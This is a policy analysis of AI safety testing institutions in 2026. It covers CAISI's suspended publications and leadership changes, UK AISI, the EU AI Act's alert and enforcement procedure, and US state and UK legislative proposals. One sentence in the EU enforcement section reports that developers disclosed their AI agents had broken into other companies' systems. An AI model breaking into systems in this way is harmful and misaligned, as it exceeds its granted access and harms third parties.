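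Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not disclose why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. His departure left federal AI oversight without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, who directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, took over as acting director while keeping that job.

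An acting head who also runs another organisation has less time to argue for a finding in meetings, and probably less standing to refuse an instruction. CAISI was already missing from some of those meetings. Earlier in July, the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. The White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI, even though CAISI's job includes assessing cyber risks.

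### The end of published assessments

Between the two departures, about a week after Trump signed his June executive order on testing advanced models, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. This account comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose article Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials had also made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

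The case for the halt was national security. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed to give security more weight in model evaluation. A detailed report on how well a model breaks into networks could help an attacker choose which model to use, and a report on weak safeguards could show the attacker where to start in bypassing them. Officials also need time to warn the owners of vulnerable systems.

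That is a good reason to delay some reports and cut details from others, but a weak one for stopping them all. UK AISI went on publishing the hacking results of leading American models, so withholding American reports kept little from a determined attacker. Secrecy is even less useful for Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. CAISI had published assessments of two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and such reports can help American companies decide whether a cheap model is safe to use.

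Some officials instead suspected that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model evaluation. They also thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memo from the same week discussed AI threats and mentioned security officials but not CAISI.

The halt was supposed to last while the government implemented the order. The administration said in August that the order's testing framework was ready, and Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. The reports had still not resumed by 8 November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Officials may consider the order only partly implemented, but because the halt has no end date, they can continue it for as long as they like.

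CAISI continued to test models and share results inside the government, so the people who lost most were outside the executive branch. Legislators could no longer read the assessments before voting on an AI bill, nor could companies before buying a model. The president's advisers could still get them, so in principle CAISI's influence in the White House could have grown while its public influence disappeared.

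### Closer to the president

In September, Trump started calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This is the office's third name. It was the AI Safety Institute under Biden, and the first name change dropped the word "safety". A new name gives an office no new powers, but it signals to staff and companies what the government wants the office to prioritize.

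The reporting line had already started to move around April, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, to manage CAISI jointly. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to the news site The Information, which also reported on 12 October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to the two men. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

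The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same change at different stages, and both rely on unnamed sources.

Critics fear that political appointees will alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press gives no example of an altered finding, but such changes would be hard to detect. Cairncross, reportedly one of the two men at the top of the new reporting line, also helped to stop the publications that would let outsiders check. An informal reporting line may also leave no record of who asked for a change.

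Supporters answer that closeness to Trump could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the export-control decision in June. An evaluator three levels below the decision-maker can be independent and still never be heard. However, moving three senior people out of a small office could weaken the testing that makes their advice useful.

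The new reporting line may also change what CAISI tests. On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that appointments like Clayton's frame model safety as a national security matter and push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. A testing office that answers to security officials could, for example, never test whether a model discriminates against job applicants, even if it reports every result honestly.

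CAISI could brief the White House and still publish its findings. Its leaders could tell the president the day they have a result and publish a version a month later, with security details removed. Others could then compare what the president did with what the testers found.

### One-sixth or one-eighth of the British budget

Published comparisons of the American and British budgets differ mainly because they use different figures for CAISI. The Associated Press puts CAISI's funding at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, counting only the $10 million a year that Congress provides. Transformer gives UK AISI almost six times as much as CAISI. It also counts half of a $10 million loan that CAISI receives over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which brings CAISI's total to $15 million.

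| Source | CAISI's funding | Ratio | Implied UK AISI budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | $10 million | About 8 to 1 | About $80 million |
| Transformer | $15 million | Almost 6 to 1 | Just under $90 million |

Both ratios therefore imply a British budget of $80–90 million, and rounding or exchange rates could explain the remaining difference. One-sixth better describes what CAISI had to spend in 2026, but one-eighth better reflects its long-term position because an office cannot plan permanent jobs around a two-year loan.

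UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff. If its budget is almost six times as large, it has up to about twice as much money per employee, which leaves more for computing and for building new tests.

According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This suggests that the two bodies' output differs too, but developers write those documents and may have left out findings that CAISI gave them. Money is also only one possible cause, since in the same months CAISI lost directors and had its work taken over by other officials.

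### UK AISI's friends in government

UK AISI's influence comes partly from people who hold or have held other government posts. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The person who became its interim director in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which can turn test results into advice for companies, and the institute's findings inform regulators' work.

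These links help UK AISI avoid a problem that CAISI has had all year, because someone who understands the tests is present when ministers discuss them. They also bring the institute closer to ministers. Leung helps run the body that produces the evidence and also advises the prime minister, who may find that evidence inconvenient. Suppose UK AISI found a serious weakness in a model that he had just promised to use in hospitals. She would have to press the finding as an official of the institute and help manage the consequences as his adviser. Even if she handled this perfectly, outsiders would have reason to wonder whether the finding had been changed before publication.

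UK AISI has about as little formal protection from political control as CAISI. Ministers could cut its budget, replace its head or hold back a report. The main difference in 2026 was that UK AISI kept publishing. Its reports included unwelcome findings about American companies, but these are weak evidence of its independence from British ministers. A critical report on a system that the British government had bought would be much stronger evidence.

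### Dependence on the companies

An evaluator can be free of political control and still depend on the companies it tests. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines *regulatory capture* as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, lobbying that leads to a policy that serves the public interest is not capture.

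The study draws on interviews with 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about American AI policy. It sorts industry influence into 15 mechanisms, and several of them apply to testing:

- *Agenda-setting*, which came up in 15 interviews. Companies can steer attention towards some dangers and away from others, and their own metrics can become the standard ones.
- *Information management*, in 9 interviews. A company decides which facts to share, as OpenAI did when it gave METR the internal scores that METR's judgment of GPT-5.6 Sol partly relied on.
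- *The revolving door*, in which people move between companies and government.
- *Cultural capture*, in which officials more readily accept the views of people they know, admire or see as their own kind. Nobody has to offer them anything.
- *Private regulator capture*, in which companies influence the auditors or standards bodies that do a regulator's work.

The study counts how many experts raised a mechanism but does not measure how often that mechanism changes a policy or by how much. Nobody in the sample represented industry. The study is therefore useful for identifying mechanisms to investigate, but the evidence for each one has to come from other sources.

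There is strong evidence that staff move between AI companies and public evaluators, but only weak evidence that this biases evaluations. Burns came from Anthropic and Christiano from OpenAI, and UK AISI also recruits from AI companies. Public institutes need such people because few others know how to test a frontier model. Testers' future jobs may be a greater risk than their past ones, since a tester who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to annoy it. Wei and colleagues suggest stricter conflict-of-interest reviews, and better pay and careers in government to make leaving less attractive. Researchers could also check whether testers judge a former employer's models more gently than their colleagues do.

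There is less public evidence about developers' rights to review evaluators' reports. METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, so it was not free to publish everything it learned. A developer that reviews a draft can usefully correct mistakes or point out passages that reveal an unfixed weakness. But a right to comment is very different from a right to approve, and readers cannot tell which one applied unless the evaluator discloses it. Evaluators could easily fix this by stating who read the draft, what changes those readers requested and whether they could have stopped publication.

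Private evaluators depend on developers most directly. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit these firms' access and stop using them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on the companies' own tests or on assessors they selected. UK AISI is an exception, although it too needs the developers' permission.

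Capture is a poor explanation for CAISI's troubles in June. Security officials ordered the halt, while OpenAI defended the office and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities in a policy paper that month. OpenAI's support may have been partly self-interested, since a company might well prefer civilian engineers it knows to intelligence officials who could delay a launch. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who advises the White House, has warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow deployment.

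Public evaluators need protection from both companies and politicians, and the remedies are almost opposite. Firmer government control protects them from companies but exposes them to politicians, while handing their work to private firms does the reverse.

### Bills to give CAISI a legal basis

No law sets out CAISI's current responsibilities, so an administration can reorganise the office by instruction. Representative Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the office in law. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the abbreviation CAISI.

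Authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts the office could hire. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. By the Associated Press's ratio, the full $20 million would still leave the office with about a quarter of UK AISI's budget.

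The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, and that stability might help it recruit. But establishing CAISI in law would not by itself have prevented most of what happened in 2026. Unless the law also protected the director's post and required publication, a president could still remove a director after four days and officials could still stop the reports. A useful clause would require CAISI to publish each assessment within a fixed period. It would let security officials remove passages, but require them to tell a congressional committee what they removed and why.

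Other proposals would move the office. The broader draft by Obernolte and Trahan would take CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, with $100 million. The AI Security and Innovation Act provides only for a study of such a move. Some legislators have discussed moving the office to the Energy, State or War Department instead, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in a successful industry's products. Wei and colleagues list this problem, in which an agency with two missions achieves only one, among the possible outcomes of capture. The Energy Department would bring supercomputers and experience with handling secrets, but its secretary would have the same powers over the office.

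The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill has gone to two House committees. Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. The NSA has both, and companies would find it hard to capture. But it is an intelligence agency, and analysts told the Wall Street Journal that the publication of findings would probably stop if security agencies gained more control.

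All these bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January. Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte, and may go ahead without him. The changes they describe deal with state laws, incident reports and audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, but not with who controls CAISI.

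### Taking the choice of evaluator away from developers

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants Congress to create a federal clearinghouse for AI audits. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee them. Developers that opted in would pay fees into a common system, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit, so they could no longer pick their own.

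This addresses auditors' incentive to be lenient with a client. If the clearinghouse assigns the next job without asking the developer, an auditor who writes a blunt report is much less likely to lose future work. The common fund also keeps any firm from depending on a single client for its income.

The weak point is that participation is opt-in. A developer that expects a bad report can stay out, so the audited companies may be the ones with the least to hide. A law could require participation, or large customers could refuse to buy unaudited models. Accreditation could also leave the clearinghouse with little choice of auditors if only a few established firms can meet the standards.

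The clearinghouse could also come under political pressure. According to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so it would have the government supervise private auditors instead of doing the tests. A president could still replace the head of the clearinghouse, but the new head would have to pressure several separate firms to change their findings. That is harder than giving an order to a single office, though a head who controls accreditation and assignments could still punish a firm.

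The administration is considering a looser arrangement. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, suggested in October that independent auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. If companies choose these auditors, the auditors will again have an incentive to please them. The government could verify little without its own technical staff, so Kupor's plan would need a stronger CAISI even though private firms would do most of the work.

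New York has tried to create an evaluator independent of both the federal government and AI companies. Governor Kathy Hochul launched the country's first state-run AI testing programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and access to the state's $500 million computing partnership. The White House cannot dismiss its director or stop its reports. But as Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. From January 2027, a state law will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. This will give the scientists more information, but they still won't have access to unreleased models.

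## Laws that require someone to act on safety findings

The Binghamton scientists can publish whatever they find, and every official in New York can ignore it. A legislature can change that by attaching a duty to a finding. The possible duties form a scale of legal force:

1. *May ignore.* The official can leave the report unread.
2. *Must consider.* She has to read and weigh it, and a court may overturn her decision if she didn't. She can still decide the opposite.
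3. *Must answer.* She has to state publicly what she will do about the finding, as British ministers do for the Climate Change Committee.
4. *Must act.* A certain kind of finding triggers a stated action, such as a ban on releasing any model that crosses a threshold.

AI laws in the EU and the American states mostly place strict requirements on companies, which have to hand over information, and lax ones on the officials who receive it.

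### From a warning to a fine in the EU

The EU's AI Act has the most complete procedure. Article 68 sets up a scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, its 60 independent experts alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise on how to classify and evaluate models. Systemic risks are those from the most capable models that are large enough to affect the EU as a whole. Panel members serve two-year terms, The Brussels Times reports in *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*.

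Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, explains in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that member states pressed for national quotas on the panel, under which each country gets at least one expert and 80% of the seats, or 48, go to people from the EU and four neighbouring states. Zenner doubted that every small country had someone who knew frontier models well. The Commission can depart from the one-per-country rule if no candidate from a country meets the criteria. The quotas may make the panel more legitimate to national governments but less expert.

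The panel's strongest tool is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning to the AI Office under Article 90. The panel may send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*). It may also send one if a model seems to meet the legal conditions to be classed as a systemic-risk model, which would bring stricter duties for its developer.

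Suppose that an invented company with a global turnover of €10 billion sells a chatbot in the EU. Two panel members discover that it gives strangers working instructions for disabling the control systems of water plants. Their warning could go through six stages:

| Stage | Who has a choice | What they may do | What is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | The panel | Send a qualified alert | The alert must give facts, reasons and a contact point for the company |
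| Opening a case (Article 90) | The Commission | Use its powers to assess the matter | It must inform the AI Board, which represents member states, before it does |
| Information (Article 91) | The Commission | Demand documents and other information | The company must reply accurately or risk a fine |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The Commission | Test the model, or appoint outside experts to do it | It must consult the Board, and the company must give access or risk a fine |
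| Measures (Article 93) | The Commission | Request safeguards, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The company must comply or risk a fine |
| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission | Impose a penalty | It must hear the company first |

The two experts first have to persuade their colleagues. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. A warning supported by exactly half of a full panel would therefore not qualify, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

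The Commission can decline to act on the alert. Article 90 does not require it to explain that decision to the panel, and it has to inform the Board only if it uses its powers. If it does act, it can ask the company for its internal tests on water systems. It can also go straight to its own evaluation, since Article 92 specifically mentions investigating a systemic risk after a qualified alert. The experts it appoints may come from the panel, so the people who raised the alert might also test the model.

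The Commission can require the company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". The company can then promise a remedy, such as a filter for questions about industrial controls, and the Commission may make that promise binding and close the case. The Commission can fine the company if it breaks the promise or refuses a measure.

The maximum fine is:

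max(€15 million, 3% × annual worldwide turnover)

The maximum fine for this company is €300 million, which is 3% of its €10 billion turnover, because that is higher than the €15 million alternative. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The Commission can set a lower fine, and the Act requires it to consider the gravity and duration of the offence.

A €300 million fine equals about 11 days of the company's revenue, which might be less than it would lose by delaying a popular model. An order to withdraw the model could cost far more. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks companies have more to fear from an order to stop using a system until they can prove that it complies.

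The procedure is therefore at the top of the scale for the company, which must act on an order, and near the bottom for the Commission, which may ignore an alert under Article 90. EU courts expect institutions to examine relevant evidence carefully, which might raise the Commission's duty to "must consider", but it would take a lawsuit to settle this.

### Whether the Commission should have a choice

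There are good reasons to let the Commission decline. An alert requires only a suspicion, and 31 experts can be wrong. If every alert forced an evaluation, a few weak ones could occupy the AI Office's testers for months while a more dangerous model went unexamined. If an alert automatically led to action against a company, panel members might also hesitate to vote for one, or companies might lobby them.

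But discretion also lets the Commission weigh considerations unrelated to the model. In July 2026, after the EU announced a €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Most leading frontier developers are American. If the Commission dropped a case to avoid a trade dispute, outsiders could not tell whether it had done so for that reason or because it thought the experts were wrong.

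Requiring the Commission to answer the panel's alerts would deal with much of this. The law could give the Commission, say, 30 days to tell the panel what it will do and why, and require it to publish a version without security details later. The Commission could still disagree, and the panel would learn whether its evidence or its timing was the problem. Meeting a short deadline would take staff time, but alerts should be rare enough to keep that manageable.

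People outside the panel have fewer formal ways to raise safety findings. According to Help Net Security, the AI Office's public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. A separate anonymous channel is for people with a professional connection to a provider, and businesses that build products on a model can complain about its provider. An independent tester who finds a dangerous flaw doesn't fit either group well, but can still write to the AI Office or persuade a panel member to take up the finding.

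### What has happened since enforcement began

The Commission could investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks.

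Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the requests differently. It reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The Mondaq account is more detailed and separates the two sets of requests, so the figure of 30 probably refers to the copyright and training-data requests. If so, the number of companies that had to answer questions about dangerous capabilities is unknown and could be much smaller.

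Neither account reports a qualified alert, a Commission evaluation of a model, or a fine. An alert could have been issued without outsiders knowing, because Article 90 does not require anyone to publish it. The requests don't establish that any company broke the law, but they show that the Commission used its powers within a month. That summer, American developers had disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems.

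The expert panel may have influenced the Commission without issuing an alert. When Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act in October, she referred to the panel's recommendations and to guidance for companies on how to evaluate their models and how long to take. A legal regulator can set out these matters in writing, whereas UK AISI and CAISI have to negotiate over them. But nobody outside the Commission can yet tell what it would have done without the panel.

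The early record is too short to judge the law. A request for information takes the Commission less effort than any of its other formal steps and doesn't commit it to further action. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The six months end in early February 2027. Evaluating even one leading model by then would be much stronger evidence that the Commission intends to test companies' claims as well as collect them.

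The Act largely does not apply to some models. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transition period, but this matters less each month because developers often replace their best models. The bigger gap is for models that developers keep out of Europe, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, because the Act mainly covers models on the EU market.

### A code that independent experts drafted

The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but does not specify what a good assessment looks like. A code of practice gives that detail. The Commission appointed independent experts, many of them academics, to chair the drafting, and nearly a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups could comment. Drafts appeared in November and December 2024 and in March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright,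 and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

One change between drafts shows how much depends on the choice of what to measure. Earlier drafts listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The March 2025 draft moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider. The final code names four risks for mandatory assessment:

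- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation

Companies must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion to conclude that a particular risk is absent. Supporters of the narrower list could reply that testers have better methods for assessing hacking risks than for assessing society-wide discrimination. Critics could answer that methods improve when rules require people to measure a risk.

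The final code also requires outside evaluators unless a company's model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could become common, because few organisations can test a frontier model and companies decide how much access to give them.

Signing the code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its legal duties. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must demonstrate compliance in some other way, which may mean more questions from the AI Office. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

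Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to Soares. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign at all. Signing will look like a mistake to the signatories if the AI Office accepts a much thinner safety assessment from Meta than from them. If it holds Meta to the same standard, the experts who wrote the code will in effect have written the rule for everyone.

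Experts may therefore have had more influence through drafting the code than through their power to send alerts. An alert concerns one model and depends on the Commission's willingness to act, whereas the code shapes every assessment that a signatory makes. The Commission and the member states still had to approve what the drafters wrote.

### State laws in America

Several American states have passed or proposed laws while Congress considers its bills on CAISI. These state measures differ in who produces the safety knowledge and what anyone is required to do with it.

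| Law or programme | Who produces the knowledge | Who receives it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers | The public and the state's emergency office | The developer must follow its own safety framework |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Private certifiers | The state attorney general and the courts | A certificate would help the developer defend itself in some lawsuits |
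| California AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | Auditors enrolled with the state | The companies they audit | Duties for auditors, but no duty to accept their findings |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers | The public and the state | Developers must publish frameworks and report incidents |
| New York testing programme | University scientists | Public officials | Nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors | The audited companies, at least | An audit every year from 2028 |

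California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, though the law does not require them to use outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, a stage that outside testers rarely see.

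The office does not have to act on what it receives. From 2027 it must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary of incident reports with the companies' names removed. The summaries could reveal a trend, but they won't show legislators which companies were involved.

The strictest part of SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, which turns a voluntary promise into something close to "must act". Suppose a company's framework says it will not release a model that can attack a hardened network without human help. If its testers find that a model can do this and its executives release it anyway, the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty.

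However, the company writes the promise, so it can choose a vague threshold. It can also change the framework before the launch, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law could discourage the precise thresholds that make frameworks useful, because vague ones would be safer for companies. The penalty is also small, at up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

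The two other California bills concern outside checkers. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, the developer could use the certificate as a defence in court. Unusually, a finding would then have legal consequences without any official having to act on it. The danger is that the developer would pay for the certificate and want the most lenient certifier, while the injured person would have no say in the choice. AB 1405 would address the quality of auditors by requiring them to enrol with a state agency and giving the public a way to report misconduct. A good register helps a company find a competent auditor but doesn't make the company act on the audit.

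New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles SB 53, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated changes before she signed it, and these removed the ban. The ban would have been the clearest "must act" duty in any state law, although courts would have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable.

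Governor Hochul launched New York's AI testing programme on 10 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *New York, test indipendenti sull’AI con oltre 80 scienziati*. EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton* reports that the centre running the programme has $30 million from donors led by Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and $25 million from the State University of New York. Among other aims, the scientists will examine whether AI systems are secure, whether they compromise privacy and whether people can manipulate them, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*.

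According to Engadget, one purpose of the programme is to give public officials evidence for their decisions, but no official is required to read it. The easiest improvement would be to connect the programme to the RAISE Act. The state could let the centre's scientists examine incident reports in confidence, so that they know about more than companies choose to publish. It could also require the office that receives those reports to read and respond to the centre's findings.

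Illinois's SB 315 instead requires annual audits from 2028, so companies will no longer be able to avoid an outside check by not inviting one. Annual audits work well for checking whether a company follows its safety framework, which staff could neglect for months without anyone noticing. They are less useful for release decisions, because a developer may launch several models between audits. The law's effect will also depend on who selects the auditor and what a company risks by leaving a serious problem unfixed until the next audit.

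These state laws improve on the voluntary White House accord because they are legally binding. But most require a company only to produce or disclose a finding, and none lets an outside tester's finding stop a release.

### Britain has the testers but no statute

UK AISI is at the bottom of the scale on two counts, because a minister may ignore its findings and a developer may refuse to let it evaluate a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release, so its lack of a legal basis is harder to dismiss as a problem for later.

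In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out that no British regulator can test a model before its release or block one that poses an unacceptable risk. It called for a single independent oversight body that could impose sanctions, as ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports.

A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made a fuller case in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British AI safety, including the lack of powers to obtain models, verify companies' safety claims and stop a deployment. Developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that companies use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for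 an AI Safety and Security*. An honest company can therefore release a model that a competitor would have held back, without either breaking a rule.

The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session that would divide the work among three parties:

- Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept.
- UK AISI would supply the technical evidence.
- A new regulator would enforce the limits. It could require independent checks, pause dangerous training, block a deployment or suspend a service.

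This lets elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable, as the 1983 committee on chemicals would also have done. It would require developers to have a high-risk system reassessed whenever its abilities or safeguards change materially, so that an approval doesn't outlast the version it was based on. But the regulator, like the European Commission, would be allowed rather than required to act, so a determined minister or a timid regulator could still leave a finding unused.

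### Should UK AISI become the regulator?

Some politicians want the institute to handle enforcement. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) calls it well placed to become the regulator because of its technical expertise. An earlier government plan would not have given it that role. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, media reports suggested that a bill would make companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day.

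A single body that both assesses models and regulates them would be simpler. Few people understand frontier models, and a new regulator would compete with the institute to hire them. The 1983 committee also warned that assessors outside a regulator are less responsive to its needs and timing.

The main objection to giving UK AISI enforcement powers is that they could change how developers and the institute behave. Developers might tell the institute less about their safeguards if it could fine them. Its researchers would also have to produce evidence that could survive a court challenge, which would require fixed procedures and leave less freedom to try unusual ideas. And once the institute had approved a model, it would have a reason to play down later evidence that the approval was a mistake.

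Separation would only partly solve the first problem. If the regulator can demand the institute's results, a company's lawyers will treat talking to the institute as talking to the regulator. Parliament could limit this by letting the regulator demand access and test results, but not what engineers voluntarily tell the institute about unfixed weaknesses, unless there is an immediate danger. Such a rule would be awkward to draft, though aviation authorities use comparable protections to get pilots to report their own errors.

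On balance, the committee's separate regulator looks better, mainly because Britain already has a working institute, and changing its job could damage it. The argument would be weaker in a country with neither body. The regulator would need its own technical staff, even if small, because officials who cannot understand a test report will either accept everything in it or ignore it.

### The government's position

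Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but no government bill has followed. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that he would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if circumstances required it (cited in ITPro's *Reports*). Weeks later, UK AISI's access was interrupted. That seems like the kind of circumstance he had in mind, but the government negotiated instead of legislating. It also rejected a "kill switch" for shutting down AI models in an emergency, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

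A backbench Labour MP, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence and restrict its precursors. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill defines superintelligence by its capacity to make the authorities ineffective and so damage national security. The bill has no government backing and little chance of becoming law. It would also be hard to use the bill to make anyone act on test results, because nobody has agreed which results would show that a model meets the definition.

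Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that international agreement on common principles should come before national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027, but thinks governments may need to start on safeguards before then. He has set no timetable for a British AI bill. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, would toughen rules for essential services and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but Burnham acknowledged that it does not fully address the wider problems of AI.

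In a letter that Burnham asked it to publish, UK AISI warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will work for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham cited the letter in public and set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. No law required him to do either, and no law requires his successor to do so.

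Britain has some reason to wait for other countries. Most leading developers are in the United States or China, and a British ban on a model would not stop its development or use elsewhere. A company might also delay its British launch to avoid a stricter test, so British hospitals and firms would get new tools later. A common G20 standard would reduce both problems.

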